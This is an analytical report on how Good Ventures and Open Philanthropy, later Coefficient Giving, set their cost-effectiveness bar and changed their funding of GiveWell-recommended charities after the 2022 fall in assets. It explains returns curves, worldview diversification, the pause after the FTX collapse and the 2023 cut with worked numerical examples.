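# Good Ventures' funding of GiveWell-recommended charities after the 2022 fall in its assets

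## The organisations and the commitments they made from 2020 to 2026

Good Ventures is the philanthropic foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of its giving pays for health programmes in poor countries, and it leaves many of those choices to GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches which charities save or improve the most lives per dollar and publishes the results for any donor to use. In November 2021, the foundation's advisers tentatively planned to put $500 million a year into GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 and 2023. After the foundation's assets fell, it committed $350 million for 2022 and a total of $300 million for 2023 to 2025. It then committed $1 billion for 2026.

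The advisers work at Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff study causes, estimate what grants would achieve and recommend the ones they like, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. When Good Ventures republished the 2021 plan on its site, it noted that "we" meant both bodies, "who work as partners". In practice, the two act as a single decision-maker.

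GiveWell is the oldest of the three. It directed around $1.5 million to charities in 2010, according to its *We aim to cost effectively direct around 1 billion annually by 2025* (2021). Tuna and Moskovitz launched Good Ventures in 2011, according to Carbonara's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (2025). Open Philanthropy then developed within GiveWell as a project with the couple, and became independent in June 2017. GiveWell sold the project's assets and transferred the project's staff to a new company. The GiveWell board members who had no conflict of interest unanimously approved this.

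GiveWell and Open Philanthropy kept close ties after they separated. Berger and Oehlsen, writing for Open Philanthropy in October 2023, noted that Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sat on Open Philanthropy's board, that Tuna sat on GiveWell's, and that Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had begun his career at GiveWell. These ties may bias Open Philanthropy's praise of GiveWell as the "gold standard". There may also be a bias against GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) included a guess that its staff mildly favour their in-house work over GiveWell's, and gave that as a reason to make the 2026 grant slightly more generous.

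Open Philanthropy and GiveWell look for different things to fund. For example, GiveWell has said that Open Philanthropy is more likely to fund the development of a new vaccine, while GiveWell is more likely to fund the rollout of an existing one. GiveWell typically recommends bednets against malaria, preventive malaria drugs for small children, and vitamin A supplements at about $2 per child per year. It estimates that its top charities prevent a death for roughly $5,000.

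### Why the money moves with technology shares

Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put Moskovitz's own fortune at about $10 billion, with another $10 billion already in the foundation. His fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, and from Asana, the project-management software company he started in 2008. In December 2021, Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* linked the planned rise in GiveWell funding to his "gravity-defying" Facebook stock and a stake in Asana worth $7 billion. Four years later, all of Asana was worth $3 billion by Coacci's figure, while Meta had reached $1.6 trillion. The couple also held a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic, which they moved into a nonprofit vehicle.

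Few large foundations gain or lose as much as Good Ventures does when the share prices of a couple of companies change. Open Philanthropy plans around its "available assets", the money it expects to help give away over the years, most of which is Good Ventures'. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away virtually everything within their lifetimes. A fall in share prices reduces the amount they can give, but has not changed that intention.

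### Portfolios, the bar and the units

Open Philanthropy has long run two portfolios. Global health and wellbeing (GHW) covers GiveWell's recommendations, global health research, aid policy, farm animal welfare and related programmes. Global catastrophic risks (GCR) covers the dangers of advanced AI, biosecurity, and building up the fields that study these risks. Staff called the GCR portfolio "longtermist" until 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* explains that they changed the name because these risks could also kill many people in the near future. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that about 70% of all funding through 2022 went to GHW and 30% to GCR.

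Within GHW, Open Philanthropy compares grants against a *bar*, the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant now rather than save the money or spend it elsewhere. Its staff derive the bar from a rough model of the grants they could make over the coming decades. Farm animal welfare has its own bar, and GCR staff rank their grants in tiers instead.

Open Philanthropy uses a common unit to apply the same funding bar to malaria nets and higher incomes. The unit, 1x, is the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Each dollar of a 1,000x grant does as much good as giving $1,000 to people who earn $50,000 a year.

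Health enters through the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, roughly one year of healthy life lost. The measure adds the years that people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with the second kind weighted by severity. Saving someone who goes on to live ten more years averts ten DALYs. Sparing someone ten years of a condition 20% as bad as death averts two. Since November 2021 Open Philanthropy has valued averting one DALY at $100,000, and the conversion is then a division:

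- a grant that averts a DALY for $100 scores $100,000 ÷ $100 = 1,000x;
- a grant that averts a DALY for $50 scores $100,000 ÷ $50 = 2,000x.

For income, a bar of 2,000x means raising four people's incomes by about 1% for a year for every $1 spent. Between November 2021 and July 2026, the published bar ranged from about 1,000x to slightly over 2,000x, so the highest bar required about twice as much health benefit per dollar as the lowest.

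Until November 2021 Open Philanthropy valued a DALY at $50,000, so 1,000x in older figures means $50 per DALY, which is now 2,000x. The comparison isn't exact, because when Open Philanthropy changed this value it also began to count fewer DALYs for the death of a child. In the same technical post, it wrote that it wasn't very confident that the bar, or the estimates it compares with the bar, were right to within a factor of two.

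GiveWell uses "10x cash" to mean that each dollar does ten times as much good as a dollar given to people in extreme poverty, and 10x was its threshold in October 2023. In its 2021 post, Open Philanthropy valued a dollar of such cash at very roughly 100x in its own units, because the recipients were about a hundred times poorer than the person earning $50,000 whom it used as a baseline. By that estimate, GiveWell's 10x was roughly equivalent to Open Philanthropy's 1,000x, but the conversion depends on judgement, and Coefficient Giving revised it substantially in 2025.

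### Plans and commitments

The table shows each year's commitment beside the earlier figure it replaced, if there was one. Announcement dates are in brackets.

| Year | Earlier figure | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $100 million |
| 2021 | – | $300 million (November 2021) |
| 2022 | $500 million, tentative (November 2021) | $350 million (July 2022) |
| 2023 | $500 million, tentative (November 2021) | $100 million, from $300 million for 2023–25 (October 2023) |
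| 2024 | – | $100 million, from the same sum |
| 2025 | – | $100 million, from the same sum |
| 2026 | $175 million (December 2025) | $1 billion (July 2026) |
| 2027 | – | $1.5 billion (November 2026) |
| 2027–28, malaria only | – | $2 billion (November 2026) |

GiveWell often spends money committed for one year in a later year, and both organisations call the amount held over a "rollover". In 2021 GiveWell planned to carry about $110 million into 2022, a fifth of what it expected to raise from all donors, because it expected to find better uses for the money later.

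The $500 million figures come from Berger (2021), *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*. He called the plans tentative. In his first footnote, he wrote that modest changes in GiveWell's other fundraising would not affect them, but that "we could revisit either direction if there were material updates to our available assets". He also listed the bar and newly discovered opportunities as possible reasons for a change. By October 2023 all three had changed. Axios omitted the qualification, reporting that Open Philanthropy "will give" $500 million in each of the two years and that the payments were expected to continue indefinitely.

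Good Ventures' "cut" to GiveWell's funding can refer to either of two events. In July 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) announced $350 million. This was 30% less than planned but 17% more than the year before, and Berger and Favaloro fairly presented it as smaller growth than projected. In October 2023, annual support fell by 71%, from $350 million to $100 million, which returned it to the 2020 level. A charity that had budgeted on the 2021 plan would have been disappointed both times, although funding did not fall below the previous year's total until 2023.

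Open Philanthropy had planned $1 billion for 2022 and 2023 together, but $450 million was eventually assigned to those years. In October 2023 it committed $300 million and let GiveWell decide when to spend it. According to GiveWell's own account, quoted in *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*, GiveWell assigned $100 million to each of the three years, although it had forecast $250 million for 2023 alone. Counting the full commitment in 2023, when it was made, would bring the two-year total to $650 million, still far short of the plan.

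GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments*, prepared for a meeting in August 2023, told its board to expect less than the $350 million of 2022. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that GiveWell had been spending its 2022 money slowly because it expected this drop. That should have made the change gentler for the charities than the table suggests.

The later figures rose just as abruptly. Coefficient Giving's initial $175 million for 2026 was already 75% above the annual rate of the previous three years. Seven months later it raised the figure to $1 billion, mainly because it now expected much more future giving from Good Ventures and others. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described this as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". But four months later, on 30 November, Reid (2026) announced another $3.5 billion in *$3.5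 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, for a total of $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. By that date Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell-recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373 million, so most of the year's $1 billion had not yet reached a charity. Coefficient Giving used to make the grants itself on GiveWell's recommendation, but it will give the malaria money to GiveWell, which will make those grants.

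### What happened to the assets

Open Philanthropy reported the changes in its assets as percentages, without dollar totals, and the starting points differ:

- In July 2022 Berger and Favaloro wrote that available assets had declined by about 40% since the end of 2021, because of the stock market.
- Looking back on the whole of 2022, Berger wrote that they had "lost almost half their value".
- In October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen put them about a third below the end of 2021.
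- In December 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' available assets were up roughly 50% since the end of 2023.

On a scale where the assets at the end of 2021 equal 100, they were near 60 in July 2022, a little above 50 at the end of that year, and about 67 in October 2023. If they were still around 67 at the end of 2023, a 50% rise would have brought them back to about 100 by December 2025. This estimate is rough because the 50% rise covers only Good Ventures, while the other figures cover everything Open Philanthropy expected to help give away.

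The funding did not track the assets. Open Philanthropy committed $350 million when the assets stood at about 60, then $100 million a year when they stood at about 67, so the deep cut came after a partial recovery. In December 2025, the assets were perhaps back to their level when Berger planned on $500 million a year, but the commitment was $175 million. The fall in share prices started the cuts, but most of the reduction must have come from how high Open Philanthropy set its bar and how much of the money it meant for global health.

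## How the bar is set, and why GiveWell's funding moves most when it changes

Open Philanthropy sets its bar by estimating how much good the last dollar it ever gives away would do. In its July 2022 post on the GiveWell allocation, Open Philanthropy started from an ideal case, in which staff know the cost-effectiveness of every grant they could make that year and in each of the next 50. They would then:

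1. rank all the grants, from every year, by expected cost-effectiveness;
2. set aside money for the best grant, then the next best, and so on until the money runs out;
3. use the cost-effectiveness of the last grant they can afford as the bar for everything else.

The 50 years reflect Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give the money away within their lifetimes. If their assets shrink, the money runs out higher up the list, where the grants are better, so the bar rises.

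Comparing grants made in different years requires adjusting for the return that unspent money earns. At 7% a year, $1 million invested in 2022 grows to about $2 million by 2032 (1.07^10 = 1.97). A $1 million grant in 2022 therefore ranks equally with a $2 million grant in 2032 that does the same amount of good.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Child mortality and extreme poverty are falling, so some of the cheapest ways to help will disappear, and new funders may pay for others. But research might turn up better ones. Nobody can list the next 50 years of grants in advance, so staff simulated these factors many times with different random values. They concluded that Open Philanthropy should spend 8–10% a year of the assets it plans to use for programmes like GiveWell's. With a 7% return, spending 9% a year reduces both the assets and the annual grants by about 3% a year. In November 2021 Open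 Philanthropy suspected that this slow decline might be a flaw in the model.

Under the 8–10% rule, staff set the bar so that next year's grants above it add up to that share of the assets. If assets fall by 40%, total spending should fall by about 40% too, other things being equal, but the programmes shouldn't all take the same cut.

### GiveWell's flatter returns curve

GiveWell's recommendations are *elastic*, meaning they stay almost as cost-effective when donors put in more money. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a bednet charity whose first $10 million scores 1,100x. The next $10 million might score 1,000x, because the charity can buy more nets for an area with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might score 2,000x on its first $10 million and only 500x on its next, because there are few specialists left to hire. If the bar rises from 1,000x to 1,050x,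 the bednet charity loses half its funding, while the research charity loses nothing.

Open Philanthropy describes this with a curve:

marginal cost-effectiveness ∝ spending^(−η)

Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next dollar, and η (eta) measures how steeply it falls as spending grows. Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for GiveWell, so doubling spending multiplies the value of the next dollar by 2^(−0.375) = 0.77, a fall of 23%. For research and advocacy, staff assumed something closer to η = 1, or logarithmic returns, where doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar. A 10% rise in the bar therefore cuts spending by about 22% for GiveWell and by about 9% under logarithmic returns.

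Neither number is well supported. Open Philanthropy got 0.375 by fitting a curve to GiveWell's projections of its own opportunities, but GiveWell was quite unsure of those projections and didn't want to defend them. The η = 1 for research was a starting assumption.

This example, with budgets invented for this report, shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a funder spends $100 million on each of the two kinds of work, and the next dollar does equal good in both. The total budget then falls by 40%, to $120 million.

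| | GiveWell-like (η = 0.375) | Research-like (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget before | $100 million | $100 million |
| Budget if both take a 40% cut | $60 million | $60 million |
| Value of the next dollar then (old bar = 1) | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| Budget once the margins are equal again | $46 million | $74 million |
| Value of the next dollar then | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Final cut | 54% | 26% |

After equal cuts, an extra dollar does much more good in research than in the GiveWell-like programme, so the funder should move money to research until an extra dollar does equal good in both. If b is the new bar as a multiple of the old one, the GiveWell-like budget is 100 × b^(−1/0.375) and the research budget is 100 × b^(−1). They add up to 120 when b is about 1.34, a 34% rise in the bar. The GiveWell-like programme, which is the more elastic of the two, takes more than two thirds of the total cut.

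GiveWell's other donors make Open Philanthropy's share even more sensitive to the bar. Berger and Oehlsen pointed out in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* that these donors will fund many of GiveWell's best grants whatever Open Philanthropy does, so Open Philanthropy ends up funding grants closer to the bar. GiveWell expected to raise $500–600 million in 2022, including $350 million from Open Philanthropy. At the upper figure, other donors would supply $250 million. If a higher bar then ruled out a tenth of the $600 million in grants, Open Philanthropy could withdraw $60 million, or 17% of its own contribution. Farm animal welfare, by contrast, has so few other funders that some of the best grants would often go unfunded without Open Philanthropy.

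GiveWell's funding also moves most because of how Open Philanthropy budgets. It gives its in-house programmes annual budgets and leaves many of the choices within them to specialist staff. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that about 75% of the in-house GHW spending projected for 2024 came from budgets already promised to programme officers. That money was hard to take back, regardless of the curves, while the GiveWell allocation had yet to be decided.

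### Why the bar fell in 2021

Before 2019, Open Philanthropy often used a bar of 100x, roughly the value of giving cash to very poor people. In 2019 it raised the bar to about 1,000x, its estimate for the best GiveWell opportunities that still lacked funding. The bar was still near 1,000x in November 2021, but the units had changed, so the actual standard was about 20% lower.

The main change was doubling the value of a DALY. Open Philanthropy cited a survey of poor families in Kenya and Ghana, whose answers implied that an extra year of life was worth 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Research on life satisfaction suggested about four. Staff settled on two because they didn't want to stray far from GiveWell's 1.6 or make a large change that they might have to reverse.

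Plant (2022), writing for the Happier Lives Institute in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, objected that this trade-off draws on opposing theories of wellbeing without choosing between them. Plant also argued that Open Philanthropy's commitment to backing several plausible outlooks should lead it to fund one based on people's reports of their happiness. The objection matters because a different exchange rate between health and income would change the ranking of grants as well as the level of the bar.

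Open Philanthropy also began to count 51 DALYs for a young child's death from malaria, where the life tables for Kenya would give 68. These two changes had different effects on different grants at 1,000x:

- **Saving a child:** the most that Open Philanthropy would pay to avert such a death rose from about $3,400 (68 × $50) to $5,100 (51 × $100).
- **Raising incomes:** the standard didn't change.

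Each dollar spent on preventing child deaths now scored about 1.5 times as much as before. About half the benefit of GiveWell's charities came from higher incomes and half from lives saved, so a typical dollar scored 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 times as much. To keep the same standard, Open Philanthropy would have had to raise its bar to roughly 1,300x. It kept the bar at 1,000x because it expected to have more money.

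Rising share prices had increased the available assets, and staff also expected more from other donors, including people who had become rich from cryptocurrency. They thought total future funding for GiveWell's recommendations had doubled since their 2019 forecast, which lowers the bar by 23% on the curve. Favaloro gave a similar figure in Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*, saying that new donors were lowering GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness by 20–30%. The simulation also supported a lower bar, since its recommended spending rate was about 9% of assets a year, well above the pace Open Philanthropy had reached.

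GiveWell's discoveries slightly offset this. In 2020 it found about $210 million of grants that scored at least 10x cash. Extending the curve from there gives about $380 million at 8x or better, and in 2021 GiveWell expected to find roughly $400 million, although it had only recently begun to look for grants below 10x. Berger saw growth in these opportunities as one reason to give more, but also as a reason not to lower the bar too far. He argued that if GiveWell found far more good grants than expected, Open Philanthropy's other programmes probably would too. This was part of his case for announcing amounts in advance rather than promising to fund everything above a fixed bar.

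Open Philanthropy doubted that research or advocacy could absorb the new money at a much higher bar. About 5 million children under five die each year, and preventing all those deaths would cost $20–35 billion a year if GiveWell's cost-effectiveness held at any scale. Spending $3 billion a year ten times as effectively would therefore have to do as much good as ending child mortality. Open Philanthropy didn't consider this decisive, only a sign of how hard it would be to beat GiveWell by a lot at that scale. Beating it by a factor of two would require much less, so the bar still had room to rise later.

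### The 2022 decision

By July 2022, Good Ventures' assets had fallen 40%. The spending rule alone would have cut the planned $500 million to $300 million, and GiveWell's flatter curve implied a deeper cut. But Open Philanthropy had also raised its estimate of the grants GiveWell would find for 2022 at 8x cash or better, from about $430 million to at least $600 million, an increase of 40%.

Both changes raised the bar, since there was less money and more competition for it. After adjusting the model for both, and for limits on how fast the other programmes could grow, staff arrived at a bar of 1,100x to 1,200x. This is a smaller rise than the 34% in the illustration above, probably because their underlying model put all GHW spending on a single curve. On GiveWell's curve alone, a 40% cut raises the bar by 21% (0.6^(−0.375) = 1.21).

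That bar was consistent with giving GiveWell between $250 million and $450 million, depending on what else GiveWell found and how much others gave. Open Philanthropy chose the middle of the range. It committed early because other donors would have had less reason to give if it had waited to fill whatever gap they left. Even after the cut, the amount was more than the $300 million given in 2021, because the original plan had been to increase funding by 67%.

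### How wrong the calculation could be

Open Philanthropy was uncertain about the bar by a factor of two, which is much larger than the move from 1,000x to 1,150x. In 2019, staff did not expect their rough estimates to distinguish reliably even between 800x and 1,000x. An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can be wrong if estimates for GiveWell and for in-house grants err by different amounts. Open Philanthropy admitted that its own calculations compared "very unfavorably" with GiveWell's for thoroughness, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving revised the comparison substantially in GiveWell's favour.

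Outsiders can't check the simulation either. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy hoped to share the analysis and code, and in July 2022 it hoped to publish within a year. It doesn't appear to have done so. The copy of the 2022 post on Coefficient Giving's site still includes the hope to write more. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving again cited "our modeling" to support smoothing funding over time, without explaining the model. Emily Oehlsen did publish a paper on the portfolio's general method, which includes the principle of equalising marginal returns. The paper's abstract appears in Coefficient Giving's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024).

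GiveWell's figures allow a rough test of η. In July 2022 it expected to find up to about $750 million of grants at 6x cash or better, according to *An update on GiveWell's funding projections*. With $600 million available at 8x, a curve with η = 0.375 would put about $1.3 billion at 6x or better. GiveWell's figures instead fit an η of about 1.3, which is steeper than the assumption for research. This may only mean that GiveWell hadn't yet looked hard for grants between 6x and 8x, and that the curve flattens after a few years of searching. But Open Philanthropy was deciding on a single year's money, and over that period the case for cutting GiveWell hardest seems weaker than η = 0.375 implies.

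Later allocations moved about as much as the 0.375 curve implies. When the bar rose to about 2,000x in 2023, the curve implied a cut of 77%, and the actual cut was 71%. When Coefficient Giving halved the bar in 2026, the curve implied 6.3 times as much money, and GiveWell got 5.7 times as much. The funder seems to have acted as though it believed its curve, but that isn't evidence that the curve is right.

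Open Philanthropy's answer to part of this uncertainty was that modest errors are cheap. Giving GiveWell $100 million too much or too little, it estimated, would lose only about as much good as spending $5 million on nothing. When the allocation is right, the next dollar does equal good everywhere, so the first misplaced dollar costs almost nothing. The loss per dollar then grows steadily. On a graph, the total loss is roughly a triangle:

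loss ≈ ½ × amount misplaced × gap between the last misplaced dollar and the bar

Misplacing $100 million would cost $5 million only if the gap were 10% of the bar. GiveWell's curve is close to this, since going from $350 million to $450 million lowers the value of the next dollar by 9%. Because the gap widens with the error, misplacing $200 million would cost about four times as much, or $20 million.

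This is a good answer to someone who thinks the right figure was $400 million, but it doesn't help much if the estimates themselves are wrong. If GiveWell's marginal grants did twice as much good as the alternatives, the gap would be 100% from the first dollar, and withholding $100 million would waste about $100 million, 20 times the $5 million estimate. That estimate is also a net figure. At $5,000 per death averted, $100 million would save about 20,000 lives through GiveWell's charities, and the loss is small only if Open Philanthropy eventually spends the money on something almost as good.

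### Holding the money in a few volatile assets

None of these calculations explains why a foundation planning 50 years of grants depended so heavily on a few share prices. In *EA Forum discourse tracks actual stakes very poorly*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Jonas Vollmer complained that people there argued about how the movement spent its money but not about its failure to hedge its Meta, Asana and cryptocurrency holdings against a fall in price. He guessed that failures to preserve or increase the movement's assets had cost it $1 billion to $30 billion in 2022, roughly a thousand times the cost of its spending habits. That range is very wide and covers far more than Good Ventures.

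The returns curve offers a partial defence of taking risks, since uncertainty about the budget does little harm if the next dollar loses value only slowly as spending grows. With η = 0.375, total good grows with spending^0.625. A funder with an even chance of spending 40% more or 40% less than planned would then expect to do 98% as much good as one certain of its budget. That 2% loss is worth accepting for a higher expected return. But shares in one company don't generally offer a higher expected return than a diversified portfolio, so the funder may be accepting the loss without gaining anything. The calculation also leaves out the disruption to charities that hire for growth and then lose the money, and the expected loss is larger for programmes whose returns diminish faster.

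Open Philanthropy's posts on the 2022 and 2023 allocations don't discuss whether Good Ventures should have sold or hedged its assets before they fell. Funding was still exposed to asset prices in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving wrote that much of the future funding behind its $1 billion commitment depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.

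## The 2023 cut and the division of money between global health and catastrophic risks

Open Philanthropy divides its money between its global health and catastrophic risk portfolios and sets a separate standard in each, rather than ranking AI safety grants and bednets on one list. It uses the GHW bar to score grants by the income and healthy life they add. Scoring work against a catastrophe that way would require judging how likely the catastrophe is, how far one grant changes the odds, and how much future generations count. In 2023, a change in the division of money between the portfolios became one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving GiveWell less.

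### Worldview diversification

The policy behind the division is called worldview diversification. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who led it at the time, described it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He found several worldviews plausible, including one that favours proven charities for the global poor, one that favours helping farm animals, and one that favours preventing global catastrophes. He proposed putting significant money behind each, without saying how much.

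He started with the case against doing this. GiveWell estimated that its top charity prevented the loss of a year of life for about $100. Campaigns to make companies give up caged hens spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life gets 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for a cent. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it counts 1% as much, and none if hens don't matter. The right weight is unlikely to make the two equal. A funder that only wants to maximise expected good therefore seems to have a reason to give all its money to whichever option it thinks is best.

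Karnofsky's main answer was that causes like animal welfare and AI risk can't absorb that much money well. He guessed that giving them ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Spending one unit of money on each does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending all ten on the best does 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. But he thought further reflection could make any of the worldviews look best, and he treated their expected values as roughly similar.

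He also argued that if people with different values had to make a deal before knowing which of them would be rich, they would probably want the rich one to spend something on everybody's causes. He added that a funder with staff in many fields can move faster when it changes its mind.

For years Open Philanthropy rarely had to choose between global health and catastrophic risks. Berger wrote that the supply of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending, so its 30% share of funding through 2022 mostly reflected that limit rather than a target. By 2022 the field could absorb more money, and catastrophic-risk grants had grown more than sevenfold since 2019, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). This growth came just as Good Ventures' assets lost almost half their value, and in the autumn of 2022 Open Philanthropy decided to revisit the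 split.

### The pause of November 2022

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending another large source of funding. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been paying for work on AI risk and pandemics through the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Berger later wrote that the collapse cut his estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half.

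Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It expected to raise the standard for its longtermist grants because former FTX grantees would now apply to it for money, its own capital had fallen, and the field was growing anyway. Staff still made some small, urgent grants and honoured existing commitments. They expected no immediate change to global health funding.

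One commenter objected that the researchers and their ideas were still there, so an extra dollar should now achieve more than usual. This is compatible with a higher bar. A funder with more applicants should turn more of them away, but it should also consider moving money from other causes to fund more applicants. Open Philanthropy raised the bar within a few months and took about a year to decide about moving money.

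### Ranking 18 months of grants

When Open Philanthropy lifted the pause in early 2023, Karnofsky described how staff had set the new bar:

1. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and he merged their lists. The grant they would keep if they could make only one of two ranked higher. They also ranked some FTX-funded grants, and sometimes split a grant into slices, since a project's first million dollars may matter more than its next.
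2. Staff estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years and longtermist work received 30–50% of all funds.
3. They cut the ranking into tiers and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. With "a heavy dose of intuition", they chose to fund tier 4 and better. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, for example if a grant didn't take long to investigate.

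The annual budget works like a mortgage in reverse. With a real return r and a fixed payment each year for T years, the share of the initial capital that a funder can spend annually is:

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

At a 5% return, the capital would last 20 years if 8.0% of the starting amount were spent each year, and 50 years at 5.5%. Spending slightly under 5% would never exhaust it. Karnofsky said the choice between 20 and 50 years made no huge difference. The assumed split matters more, since raising the share from 30% to 50% increases the budget by 67%, while shortening the period from 50 years to 20 increases it by about 45%.

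About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months, by value, would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules, yet he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. The pool of candidates would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55) for that to happen. Berger later estimated that fundable opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. Growth at that rate would make up the difference in about a year and a half.

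These percentages depend on a few large grants. A commenter counted 142 longtermist grants over the period, worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up more than half of that. Moving the largest, a $39 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, across a tier boundary would change the result by 17 percentage points.

Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful. Berger wrote in 2024 that the grant would no longer meet the higher bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the venue. Berger regretted the damage to effective altruism's reputation more than the fact that the grant fell below the new bar, since a funder that would still make all the same grants after losing half its expected money is probably spending too cautiously.

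#### A budget instead of an estimate of value

In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred a funding bar based on value. Staff would estimate how much each current and future grant would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe per dollar, then fund any grant that did better than the worst one they would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt gave recommendations he trusted enough to overrule his informal judgement, and he thought staff time was better spent finding and evaluating grants.

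This seems reasonable for ranking AI safety grants against each other, but it can't show how much AI safety should get in total, because the 30–50% share is an input. It also doesn't show how far the longtermist bar rose. When a reader asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, Karnofsky had no answer, so it isn't known whether that bar rose more or less than the GHW bar, which doubled.

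Other readers asked why the money should last at least 20 years if AI might transform the world sooner. Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra capital for a "crunch time", when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10–25% chance of slower progress justified holding some back. It had also looked at the ranking of grants and didn't think those below the bar were good enough. But Karnofsky had written that spending would have to roughly double to use up the capital in 20 years. That implies spending of about 4% of capital a year, slow enough that the money would never run out. The crunch-time argument supports keeping a reserve, but it's harder to see how it supports spending as slowly as a permanent endowment.

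#### The request for a public tier list

A commenter who had worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list of tiers so that founders could learn what it wanted to fund, other donors could fill the gaps, and critics could check its judgement, as they can with GiveWell's. Others replied that readers would take a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation, and that outsiders wouldn't know most of what had gone into the ranking. Staff had also compiled the ranking quickly, so a grant might easily be one tier too high or too low.

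Several grantees said they would be happy to have their tiers published. One of them, from the Atlas Fellowship, withdrew the offer because he no longer trusted the community to interpret the numbers correctly. Several people suggested telling each grantee its tier privately. This would have avoided most of these problems and helped organisations plan, but it would not have helped outside critics.

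### Why the GHW bar doubled in 2023

Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons in October 2023 for raising the GHW bar from 1,100–1,200x to slightly over 2,000x:

- **Assets:** they were about a third below their level at the end of 2021.
- **The split:** Open Philanthropy planned to spend less on GHW than it had expected to, partly because of the fall in assets and partly because opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks had grown.
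- **Better alternatives:** new programmes in areas such as South Asian air quality, global aid policy and global health research had found more grants that looked better than GiveWell's marginal ones.

They published no calculation, and a reader who asked why the bar wasn't 1,800x or 2,200x doesn't seem to have got an answer. But the two returns curves that Open Philanthropy used in 2022 allow a rough test. The table starts from the bar of about 1,000x at the end of 2021. In its second row, GHW's share of future money also falls from 70% to 50%. This fall is only an illustration, since Open Philanthropy didn't publish a new split.

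| Change since the end of 2021 | GHW money (end of 2021 = 100) | Bar on GiveWell's curve (η = 0.375) | Bar with logarithmic returns (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets fall by a third | 67 | 1,160x | 1,500x |
| GHW's share also falls from 70% to 50% | 48 | 1,320x | 2,100x |

Lower assets can't explain a bar of 2,000x on either curve, or the timing of the increase. After Berger and Favaloro announced the 2022 bar, assets partly recovered, yet the bar rose by about three quarters. By March 2024 assets were only 25% below their end-of-2021 level, and the bar was still about 2,000x.

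Probably little of the money cut from GiveWell went to AI risk at first. Berger wrote that catastrophic-risk grantmaking hadn't increased much in 2023, when the expansion was mostly in staff. Berger and Oehlsen expected total spending on global health and wellbeing (GHW) to return to roughly its 2021 level. GiveWell had received $300 million for 2021 and would now receive $100 million a year, which left up to $200 million a year for other GHW programmes. The money therefore mostly moved within GHW compared with 2021, although the new split between GHW and catastrophic risks also cost GiveWell a lot of the growth in funding that Open Philanthropy had planned.

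This argument depends heavily on the claim that the in-house alternatives were better, and Berger and Oehlsen were unsure of it. They expected a gap of perhaps 0–30% between their bar and GiveWell's, and said that it might shrink or reverse. By late 2025, GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving now considered GiveWell's threshold about level with that of its own other global health work.

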